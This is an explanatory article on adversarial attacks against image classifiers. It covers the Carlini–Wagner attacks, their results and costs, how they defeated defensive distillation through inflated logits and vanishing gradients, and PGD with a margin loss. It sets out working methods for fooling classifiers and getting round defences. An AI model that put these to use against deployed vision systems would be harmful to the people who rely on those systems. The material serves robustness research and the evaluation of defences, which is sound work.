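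For each run of the $L_2$ attack within the $L_0$ attack, Carlini and Wagner start $c$ at a low value such as $10^{-4}$ and double it until the attack succeeds or $c$ reaches a limit such as $10^{10}$. If each round freezes one pixel, reducing the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 16 takes 768 rounds. To reduce the computation, each round starts from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one. The attack freezes pixels greedily and never unfreezes them, so the final set of pixels may not be the smallest possible.

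### The L-infinity attack

The $L_\infty$ distance is differentiable almost everywhere, but its gradient is nonzero only for the input value that has changed most. Carlini and Wagner first tried minimising $c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty$ directly, but gradient descent got stuck.

Suppose an image has two values, which have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. At each step, the hinge raises both changes by 0.01, and the penalty lowers only the larger one by 0.02. After one step the changes are 0.49 and 0.50, and after another they are 0.50 and 0.49 again, so the distance never falls. The problem is worse in an image with thousands of values, because the penalty still lowers only one change at a time.

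The remedy is to penalise every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_\delta \; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i (|\delta_i| - \tau)^+.$$

With $\tau = 0.45$, both values in the example are above the threshold, so both fall by 0.01 per step until they get there. (The printed formula has $\delta_i$ without the absolute value. Taken literally, it would let the attack darken pixels for free.)

The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1, which permits any change. If all changes are below $\tau$ at the end of a round, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from the solution it just found. Otherwise it stops. At this rate $\tau$ takes 18 rounds to fall below 0.16, the average result on MNIST, and 42 to fall below 0.013, the average on CIFAR-10. The attack chooses $c$ in the same way as the $L_0$ attack.

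### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images that the Inception v3 network had classified correctly. The table gives mean distances for the easiest target and a random target, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. They wrote their own versions of the two gradient-sign attacks and of DeepFool, an untargeted attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. The saliency-map attack (JSMA) works in the opposite direction from their $L_0$ attack, starting with no changed pixels and adding the most useful ones. It ranks pixels by their effect on either the logits or the probabilities.

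| Distance and attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | ImageNet, easiest | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$: Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| $L_2$: DeepFool | 2.11 | – | 0.85 | – | 0.91 | – |
| $L_0$: Carlini–Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 5.9 | 13 | 48 | 410 |
| $L_0$: saliency map, logits | 20 | 56 | 20 | 58 | (0%) | (0%) |
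| $L_0$: saliency map, probabilities | 17 | 45 | 25 | 110 | (0%) | (0%) |
| $L_\infty$: Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| $L_\infty$: iterated gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) |
| $L_\infty$: fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) |

The three new attacks succeeded on every image. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, so about a fifth of the images needed no change for the easiest target. This lowers the mean for every attack in that column.

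The clearest gain is in $L_0$, where the new attack changed about a third as many pixels on MNIST as the better version of the saliency-map attack. The saliency-map attack could not run on ImageNet, because it compares pairs of values and an image has about $2^{36}$ pairs. The new attack changed 410 pixels for a random target, less than 0.5% of the image.

The $L_2$ evidence is weaker, because the table compares the attack only with DeepFool and includes no earlier targeted attack. Rony and colleagues later ran untargeted versions of both. Their Carlini–Wagner distances were close to the original ones, at 1.40 on MNIST and 0.15 on CIFAR-10, but DeepFool did much better than in the original test, with a distance of 0.18 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DeepFool beat the Carlini–Wagner attack, with a distance of 0.38 against 0.47, though DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. The fivefold lead on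 CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to how Carlini and Wagner implemented DeepFool.

The MNIST distances also don't match the ones in the comparison of objectives. The means for the easiest, random and hardest targets are 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 here, but the same hinge had means of 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 in the comparison. The squares of the numbers here are 1.85, 3.10 and 6.76, which are much closer to those means, so the comparison probably lists squared distances, which are what the attack minimises. If so, the 25% disadvantage of the cross-entropy objective for a random target is about 12% in actual distance.

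In $L_\infty$, the new attack barely beats iterated gradient sign. Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every distance and dataset, but iterated gradient sign made smaller changes for the easiest target on CIFAR-10. The new attack is clearly better only on ImageNet, where its mean distance for the least likely of 100 sampled targets was 0.01, compared with 0.03 for iterated gradient sign.

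Carlini and Wagner also write that they can give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. One step of the 8-bit scale is 0.0039, which matches the mean L-infinity distortion for the easiest target. The means for random and least likely targets are about 1.5 and 2.5 steps, so flipping the lowest bit is evidently not enough for every label. For the easiest target, both gradient-sign attacks also needed a change of only about one step.

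In another test, Carlini and Wagner started from a black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the MNIST network classify it as each digit. The saliency-map attack had earlier produced recognisable shapes for 0, 2, 3 and 5 in this test, but the new attacks produced none. The network therefore did not need recognisable shapes to assign the labels, and the earlier ones resulted from the saliency-map attack's weaker search.

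In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) measured each attack in all three distances. Their results below, for 100 MNIST images with the next digit as the target, show how differently the attacks spread their changes.

| Attack | Pixels changed | $L_2$ distance | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 44% | 2.87 | 0.66 |
| $L_0$ | 4.7% | 4.54 | 1.00 |
| $L_\infty$ | 49% | 4.09 | 0.25 |

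All these distances are larger than Carlini and Wagner's. The network assigned the target class a mean probability of 99.2% on the $L_2$ examples, which suggests that Xu and colleagues used a $\kappa$ of about 5 rather than 0.

### Running costs

Carlini and Wagner estimate that their attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, and about 10 times slower than iterated gradient sign. They estimate that their $L_0$ attack is 2 to 10 times slower than the saliency-map attack, after they made that attack's code 50 times faster. No attack took more than a few minutes per image. Only their $L_2$ code could attack hundreds of images in parallel, so they gave no exact times because the comparison would have been unfair.

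Xu and colleagues timed the original code on a single graphics card. The table gives seconds per image. The targeted attacks again use the next class as the target.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepFool | – | 0.4 | 60.2 |
| Saliency map | 0.8 | 8.4 | – |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ | 0.3 | 10.4 | 20.6 |
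| Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$ | 51.2 | 225 | 211 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_0$ | 68.8 | 367 | 608 |

On CIFAR-10 the $L_\infty$ attack took over 1,000 times as long as iterated gradient sign, far more than the estimated factor of 10. But Xu and colleagues ran iterated gradient sign untargeted at one fixed $\varepsilon$, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used it to search for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that reached a given target. The lack of parallel code also slowed the $L_\infty$ and $L_0$ attacks.

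An attacker with one image can wait four minutes, but testing a defence on 10,000 images would take 26 days at that speed. Adversarial training would be infeasible because it needs new examples at every step.

### Faster successors

Because each value of $c$ requires a separate descent, the full $L_2$ attack computed about 54,000 gradients per image on MNIST and 36,000 on CIFAR-10 in tests by Rony and colleagues. Their method, DDN, which adjusts the radius of a sphere around the original image, came within 5% of the full attack's distance on MNIST with 100 gradients. Limiting the Carlini–Wagner attack to a fixed $c$ and at most 100 steps raised its mean distance on ImageNet from 0.47 to 0.99, while DDN reached 0.38 with the same step limit.

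DDN works only for $L_2$. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to $L_0$, $L_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes) and $L_\infty$. Its attack, FMN, keeps the image inside a ball instead of on a sphere, and shrinks the ball after each success. Until the first success, FMN sets the radius to the remaining gap between the logits divided by the size of the gradient. This equals the distance to the boundary if the network is locally linear. Pintor and colleagues also returned from cross-entropy to a difference of logits, because the difference saturates less. They found FMN clearly faster than earlier attacks for $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_\infty$, and about as good as the best for $L_2$.

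Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, proposed FAB, an attack that needs neither $c$ nor a step size. At each step, FAB approximates the decision boundary with a flat surface, projects both the current image and the original onto it, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. With 10 restarts, FAB took 161 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images, compared with 944 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3,691. FAB was also stronger, leaving an average robust accuracy of 36.4% over six networks and five $L_2$ budgets, compared with 45.1% for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

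These comparisons come from the inventors of the newer attacks. Cinà and colleagues allowed every attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 steps. An attack scored 100% if, for every image, it matched the smallest change found by any of the tested attacks. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the best implementation of the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack scored 96.0%, close to DDN's 98.0%. Its worst implementation scored 65.3%, so the choice of software library mattered more than the choice between the two algorithms.

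The gap was wider on a network with a certified defence, where the Carlini–Wagner attack scored at most 60.3% and DDN scored 88.7%. The $L_\infty$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack was among the five weakest $L_\infty$ attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks, with an average score of 62.5%. Iterated gradient sign, combined with a search for the smallest $\varepsilon$, averaged 94.6%.

The newer attacks also have weaknesses. On a network that masks its gradients, the original FAB code scored 1.4% in $L_2$, while the best implementation of the Carlini–Wagner attack scored 79.0%.

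## How the attacks broke defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, which was then one of the few defences with strong published results. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that the defence cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%.

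### The defence in four steps

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network, the teacher, labels the training images with its own probabilities, and a smaller network learns from these soft labels. An ordinary label for a badly written 7 names only the class, but a soft label might give 7 a probability of 60% and 1 a probability of 40%. Defensive distillation makes both networks the same size and adds a temperature $T$ to the softmax:

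$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the cat, dog and bird example give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at temperature 100. The procedure is:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature, and save its probabilities as soft labels.
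3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Classify new images with the second network at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this should help. Soft labels should keep the network from fitting the training images too tightly. The temperature should also make the outputs less sensitive to the input, because the gradient of a probability with respect to the image is

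$$\nabla_x p_i = \frac{p_i}{T} \Big( \nabla_x z_i - \sum_l p_l \nabla_x z_l \Big),$$

which shrinks as $T$ grows if the logits stay the same. They expected the weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they wrote that the point needed further formal analysis.

### The evidence in its favour

Papernot and colleagues ran the saliency-map attack on 100 images from each dataset, targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, and let the attack change at most 112 input values. The table gives the attack's success rate at some of the temperatures they tried.

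| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10 at temperature 100, the mean gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were designed to be "approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model".

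Some of their own results already suggested another explanation. Distillation at temperature 1 barely helped, so the protection came from the higher temperature and not from training on a teacher's outputs as such, although soft labels at temperature 1 are nearly as hard as ordinary labels. On MNIST, the share of the image's values that the attack had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%, but the attack stopped at 112 values, or 14.3%. The 14.08% figure therefore probably reflects this cutoff more than the network.

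The distilled network was also extremely confident. Papernot and colleagues measured its average confidence on CIFAR-10 at temperature 20 as 81.06%, counting every wrong answer as zero. Its accuracy was 81.39%, so it must have given the images it classified correctly an average probability of about 99.6%.

### How the gradient disappears

The gradient above shrinks with $T$ only if the logits stay the same, but training at a higher temperature makes them larger. Cross-entropy at temperature $T$ depends on the logits only through $z/T$, so a network can lower it as far as it could at temperature 1 by making its logits $T$ times larger. The logits are still large at test time, when the network no longer divides them by $T$. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean $L_1$ norm of 5.8 for the logits of the undistilled network and 482, or 83 times as much, for those of a network distilled at temperature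 100.

Suppose an ordinary network gives the true class a logit 5 higher than that of its only serious rival. The rival's probability is then about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. Distillation at temperature 100 increases the difference to about 500, which reduces the rival's probability to about $e^{-500}$, or $7 \times 10^{-218}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the rival's probability as exactly 0 and the true class's as exactly 1. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify this kind of underflow, along with rounding, as a key source of error in the gradients of cross-entropy attacks.

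The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When $p_y = 1$ and every other $p_i = 0$, every term of the gradient is zero, however strongly the logits respond to the pixels. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, so many of the tiny gradients they recorded were probably exactly zero. A positive 64-bit number can be as small as about $5 \times 10^{-324}$, so with 64-bit numbers the same attack would still have had a tiny but nonzero gradient at a logit lead of 500.

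The gradient of a difference of logits, $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$, contains no probabilities. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes it 100 times larger, and the search for the constant $c$ compensates by finding a smaller value. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the target logit trailed by $m = 1$ and gained $g = 2$ per unit of distance. With $m = 100$ and $g = 200$, the decision boundary is still at a distance of 0.5, so the attack finds the same adversarial example, and the smallest $c$ that reaches the boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.005.

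L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used, stops making progress on a distilled network when it minimises cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner report that it works again if the attacker either switches to the logit hinge or keeps cross-entropy and first divides the logits by $T$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later used the same division against another CIFAR-10 defence. Cross-entropy fails here because of the scale of the logits, so its failure is not evidence that the gradient of a margin loss points in a better direction.

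### The first break

Carlini and Wagner first divided the logits by $T$ in a short note of July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, which makes three changes to the saliency-map attack. The modified attack computes gradients of the probabilities after dividing the logits by $T$, ranks pixels by a difference instead of a product, and picks one pixel at a time instead of a pair. Since probabilities add up to one, the new ranking selects the pixel that most raises the target's probability.

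On an MNIST network distilled at temperature 100, this attack reached the target class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The note gives this as 4.7% of 768 pixels, but an MNIST image has 784, so the share is 4.6%. On an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and needed to change 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner point out that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

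### Two failures that scale does not explain

Papernot and colleagues tested their defence with the version of the saliency-map attack that uses probabilities. This version fails because its gradients vanish. The version they originally published uses logits, so its gradients do not vanish, but it also fails on distilled networks.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack on distilled networks to the way it ranks pixels. For each pair of pixels, the attack adds up the effects on the target's logit and, separately, the effects on all the other logits. It considers the pair only if the first sum is positive and the second negative. Suppose a change would raise the target's logit by 10 but also raise the least likely class's logit from −100 to −85. That class would still have practically no probability, but its rise can make the second sum positive,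 in which case the attack skips a useful change. According to Carlini and Wagner, distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger.

That explanation seems incomplete. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the signs of both sums unchanged and preserves the order of their products, so the attack would choose the same pixels. If the attack fails on the distilled network and works on the ordinary one, the two networks must differ in more than scale. Perhaps the logits of very unlikely classes vary more after distillation.

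Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, attacked MNIST networks using the fast gradient sign method with a step of $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The attack's success rate was 88.03% without distillation and below 1.5% with distillation at temperature 100. Vanishing gradients could explain the drop. When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the attack returns the original image. The success rate would then be the network's ordinary error rate, which is about 1% for a distilled MNIST network.

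Dividing the logits by $T$ should then repair the attack, as it does for L-BFGS. But Carlini and Wagner write that distillation "still remains effective" after the division, and that they cannot explain why. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's report for this result, but it does not mention dividing the logits, so it is unclear who ran that experiment or how.

Changes of this kind can fool distilled networks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes fast-gradient-sign examples that were computed on an undistilled imitation and fooled networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The paper explains that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training points. But the method uses only the sign of each gradient, so a small gradient would not weaken the attack unless it rounded to zero or also pointed the wrong way. A wrong direction at the starting point would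 hurt a single-step attack more than one that recomputes the gradient many times, which may be why the iterative attacks succeeded.

### The full attacks

Carlini and Wagner then ran their $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks distilled at temperature 100. All three succeeded on every image. The table compares the mean distances for a random target with those on the undistilled networks.

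| Attack | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value, which is fair for MNIST, where the $L_2$ distance rose by 25%. On CIFAR-10 the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances rose by about 80%, although Carlini and Wagner say the $L_\infty$ attack performs about equally well on both kinds of network. These increases are further evidence that a distilled network is more than a rescaled copy of an undistilled one. The changes to the images are still small, since an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.023 is about six steps on the 0–255 scale.

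(For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, they print an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.002 on the distilled network. This must be a misprint, perhaps for 0.02. If no value changes by more than 0.002, the $L_2$ distance over 3,072 values is at most 0.11, yet the smallest the $L_2$ attack found was 0.36 on average.)

Carlini and Wagner also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. With the saliency-map attack, they reproduced the steep fall in success that Papernot and colleagues had seen as the temperature rose. With the $L_2$ attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was −0.05. Raising the temperature therefore stopped the older attack from working, but had no visible effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial examples.

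### The transfer test

In the second test, the attacker computes adversarial examples on an undefended network and tries them on the defended one, so the attack needs no gradients from the defended network. Carlini and Wagner argue that any robust defence must stop such examples from working.

An adversarial example that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's, because the two boundaries differ slightly. Carlini and Wagner therefore made the examples with the confidence parameter $\kappa$ above zero. They trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and made examples on the first with $\kappa$ ranging from 0 to 40. The share of examples that also fooled the second network rose roughly linearly until $\kappa$ reached 20 and then stayed close to 100%.

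When Carlini and Wagner replaced the second network with a distilled one, the examples still transferred, but the transfer rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$, so distillation evidently made transfer harder. The result also rules out the possibility that the direct attacks had exploited a numerical quirk of the distilled network, because these examples were generated on an undistilled network.

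The transfer test shows that examples made on an ordinary network fool the distilled one, but not how close those examples are to the original images. A larger $\kappa$ requires a larger change, and Carlini and Wagner do not report how large the changes were at each $\kappa$. The direct $L_2$ attack gives better evidence of closeness. Carlini and Wagner advise designers of defences to try both a strong attack on the defended network and a transfer of high-confidence examples from an undefended one.

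### A revised defence

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that both optimisation attacks and transferred examples could defeat their defence. They attributed its failure against optimisation attacks to gradient masking. A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still lists defensive distillation as a defence, but calls it insufficient on its own.

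Papernot and McDaniel's revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the inflated logits. The first network classifies each training image 20 times with random neurons switched off, and the spread of its logits measures its uncertainty. The second network has an extra "outlier" class, and its training labels give that class more probability where the first network was uncertain. The training loss also includes a penalty based on the same difference of logits as Carlini and Wagner's hinge.

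The new network was 97.28% accurate on MNIST, compared with 98.41% without the defence. It correctly classified or flagged many examples from the fast gradient and saliency-map attacks when their $L_2$ distance was below 4. Examples transferred from other networks did about as well as direct attacks, which suggests that masking was no longer the main obstacle. But Papernot and McDaniel tested only MNIST and called their evaluation preliminary. Optimisation attacks like Carlini and Wagner's could still evade the defence when $\kappa$ was between 2 and 2.5.

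## Projected gradient descent in the L-infinity ball with a margin loss

Defensive distillation looked strong because its designers had tested it with attacks that broke down on it. Mądry and colleagues tried to avoid this by making the attack part of the definition of what a defence should achieve. They ask for the network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

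where the expectation is an average over images and their true labels. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for weights that keep even this worst-case loss small. Other researchers had posed training in this form before, but had approximated the inner problem by a single linear step.

Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy for $L$, which suits the defender. If the largest cross-entropy in the ball is below $\log 2$ (about 0.69), the true class has more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so the ball contains no adversarial example. A large cross-entropy does not prove that the ball contains one, as copy B in the cat, dog and bird example showed. The defender's guarantee also requires the true maximum, but an attack finds only some point with a high loss.

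### Training against the attack

Adversarial training handles the two problems in turn:

1. Attack each image in a batch of training images, using the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images.
3. Update the weights to lower that loss, and take the next batch.

The second step relies on Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and the attack finds the worst case only approximately, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. The main drawback is that each update takes about eight times as much computation with a seven-step attack.

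The quality of the inner attack matters a great deal. The table shows the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 architecture after three kinds of training, with $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale.

| Training images | Clean images | Fast gradient sign | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Fast-gradient-sign examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

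The network in the second row was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues explain that the single-step attack produces a very restricted set of examples, to which the network can overfit. The network had no resistance to an attack that takes several steps.

### One run of the attack

PGD adds a random start to the iterated method of Kurakin and colleagues. A run on one image goes as follows:

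1. Add a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every pixel value, and clip the results to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Add the step size $\alpha$ to each value whose gradient is positive, and subtract it from each value whose gradient is negative.
4. Clip each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original.
5. Clip each value to the valid range.
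6. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

The clipping in steps 4 and 5 is the projection that gives the method its name, because it moves a point to the nearest allowed one. Clipping is enough here because the limits apply to each value separately, while projection in most other geometries takes more computation.

This example uses $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, or 8 and 2 on the 0–255 scale, and a nearly black pixel value of 1. The ball spans −7 to 9 and the valid range starts at 0, so the value must stay between 0 and 9. The random start adds 5, which gives 6. The gradients in the table are invented.

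| Step | Value before | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.3 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.0004 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | −0.02 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | −0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 |

Clipping stops the second step at the edge of the ball and the last step at the edge of the valid range. The gradient changes sign at step 3 because the other 3,071 values have also changed, and the best direction for one value depends on the others. A single-step attack cannot correct its direction in this way.

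The number of steps and the step size must suit the width of the ball. Training on CIFAR-10 uses seven steps of 2, which cover a distance of 14, while the ball is 16 wide, so a value that starts at one edge cannot quite reach the other. The hardest test uses twenty steps, which are more than enough to cross the ball. For some other tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of $2.5\varepsilon/100$, which let the attack reach the boundary from any starting point and then move along it.

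The attack script from their CIFAR-10 challenge, *pgd_attack.py*, returns the image from the last step. If the network misclassifies the image at step 12 but classifies it correctly at step 20, the attack discards the adversarial example it found. Checking the label after every step would avoid this.

Because each run starts from a random point, an attacker can repeat the run and keep any attempt that succeeds. The random start may not help a single run. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrated Adversarial Training* that one run from the original image was stronger than one run from a random point, and they did not use a random start in their tests.

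### Why the attack uses only the sign

For a small change $d$ to the input, the loss rises by approximately $g \cdot d = \sum_i g_i d_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no input value may change by more than $\alpha$, each term is at most $\alpha |g_i|$, reached when $d_i = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The sign step is therefore the steepest step under this $L_\infty$ limit, and it raises the loss by approximately $\alpha \sum_i |g_i|$. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) derive the step in the same way in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*.

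Suppose that three pixel values have gradients of 3, −1 and 0.1, and that $\alpha = 2$. The sign step changes them by 2, −2 and 2, for an estimated gain of 8.2. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest change is also 2, changes them by 2, −0.67 and 0.07, for an estimated gain of 6.7. The $L_\infty$ size of a step depends only on its largest change, so the attacker can change the second and third values by the full 2 without making the step larger. Under an $L_2$ limit, every change adds to the size of the step, and the steepest direction is the gradient itself.

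This argument covers one small step on a nearly linear loss, so it does not prove that a whole run of sign steps is the best attack. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) points out that taking the sign discards the gradient's magnitude, which might also be useful to the attacker. In the pixel example, a gradient of 0.0004 moved the value as far as a gradient of 0.3. If a gradient is so small that rounding errors determine its sign, the attack moves that pixel a full step in an arbitrary direction. Mądry and colleagues gave a more practical reason for using the sign, saying that it makes the step size simpler to choose.

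### Putting in the margin loss

Nothing in the procedure depends on which loss the attacker uses. To switch, the attacker replaces cross-entropy in step 2 with

$$L(x, y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

and leaves the rest alone. In *pgd_attack.py* this takes one option in a settings file. The script's version is a hinge loss, the negative of $\max(z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i + 50,\, 0)$. It has the same gradient as the margin loss until a wrong class leads by 50 logits, so it corresponds to a confidence parameter of $\kappa = 50$.

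Switching to a margin loss is an obvious remedy when cross-entropy has no gradient on a network. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch library, runs PGD on a distilled MNIST network with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 200 steps of 0.005. Cross-entropy leaves the robust accuracy at 1.00, so the tutorial keeps PGD and changes the loss.

Although PGD with the margin loss borrows Carlini and Wagner's objective, it has little else in common with their own $L_\infty$ attack.

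| | Carlini and Wagner's $L_\infty$ attack | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Smallest change that gives a chosen label | Any wrong label within $\varepsilon$ |
| Limit on the change | Penalty above a shrinking threshold $\tau$ | Clipping to the ball |
| Constant $c$ | Found by search | None |
| Valid pixels | tanh encoding | Clipping |
| Update | Adam | Fixed step along the sign |
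| Result for one image | A distance | Success or failure at $\varepsilon$ |

PGD needs no $c$ because it has no distance term to weigh against the loss. Most of the original argument for the logit hinge, that one value of $c$ works throughout the search, therefore does not apply to PGD. Clipping enforces the perturbation limit, and taking the sign of the gradient removes its overall scale. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven objectives therefore does not show which loss is better inside PGD, which depends on the gradient's direction and whether it rounds to zero.

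### Three attacks called "CW"

Researchers have used the name "CW", or "C&W", for at least three $L_\infty$ procedures. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) uses it for the original attack, with both $c$ and $\tau$. On MNIST, the search covered eight values of $c$ and 30 of $\tau$, and it took so much computation that the test included only 100 images.

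A widely used software library has another version of the attack under the same name. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes it as minimising Carlini and Wagner's loss within a fixed $\varepsilon$, using a change of variables instead of clipping to keep the image inside the ball. According to the documentation, the original attack takes more computation than this version and does not guarantee a change below $\varepsilon$.

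The third procedure is PGD with the margin loss, and Huang and colleagues are unusually clear that this is what they ran. They print Carlini and Wagner's objective, with its distance term and its constant $c$, and then explain that their "C&W∞" attack puts only the hinge into PGD in place of cross-entropy. They also give the settings: $\varepsilon = 0.031$, a step size of 0.003, 30 steps and $\kappa = 50$. (The hinge they print is the targeted one, which the attacker minimises, so an untargeted attack has to reverse the sign and use the true class.)

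When a paper doesn't specify which attack it used, the settings usually make this clear. A step size and a number of steps at a fixed $\varepsilon$ point to PGD, whereas a search over $c$ and a mean distance point to the original attack.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) reports that networks trained with a larger $\varepsilon$ became more accurate under PGD but less accurate under "C&W". The paper's "C&W" attack is also PGD, with the hinge in place of cross-entropy, so the loss is the more likely cause of the difference. The paper's explanation is that training on examples generated with one loss does not necessarily protect a network against examples generated with the other. A reader who mistook this attack for the original might instead attribute the result to the original's search for the smallest change.

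### The 2017 results

Mądry and colleagues included the margin version in the tests of their own networks, which they had trained against PGD with cross-entropy. The table gives the MNIST network's accuracy under attack at $\varepsilon = 0.3$; its accuracy on clean images was 98.8%. For the last two columns, the attacker computed the adversarial examples on another network and then used them on this one.

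| Attack | On the network itself | From a retrained copy | From another architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 93.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| PGD, margin loss | 94.0% | 97.0% | – |
| PGD, margin loss, $\kappa = 50$ | 93.9% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

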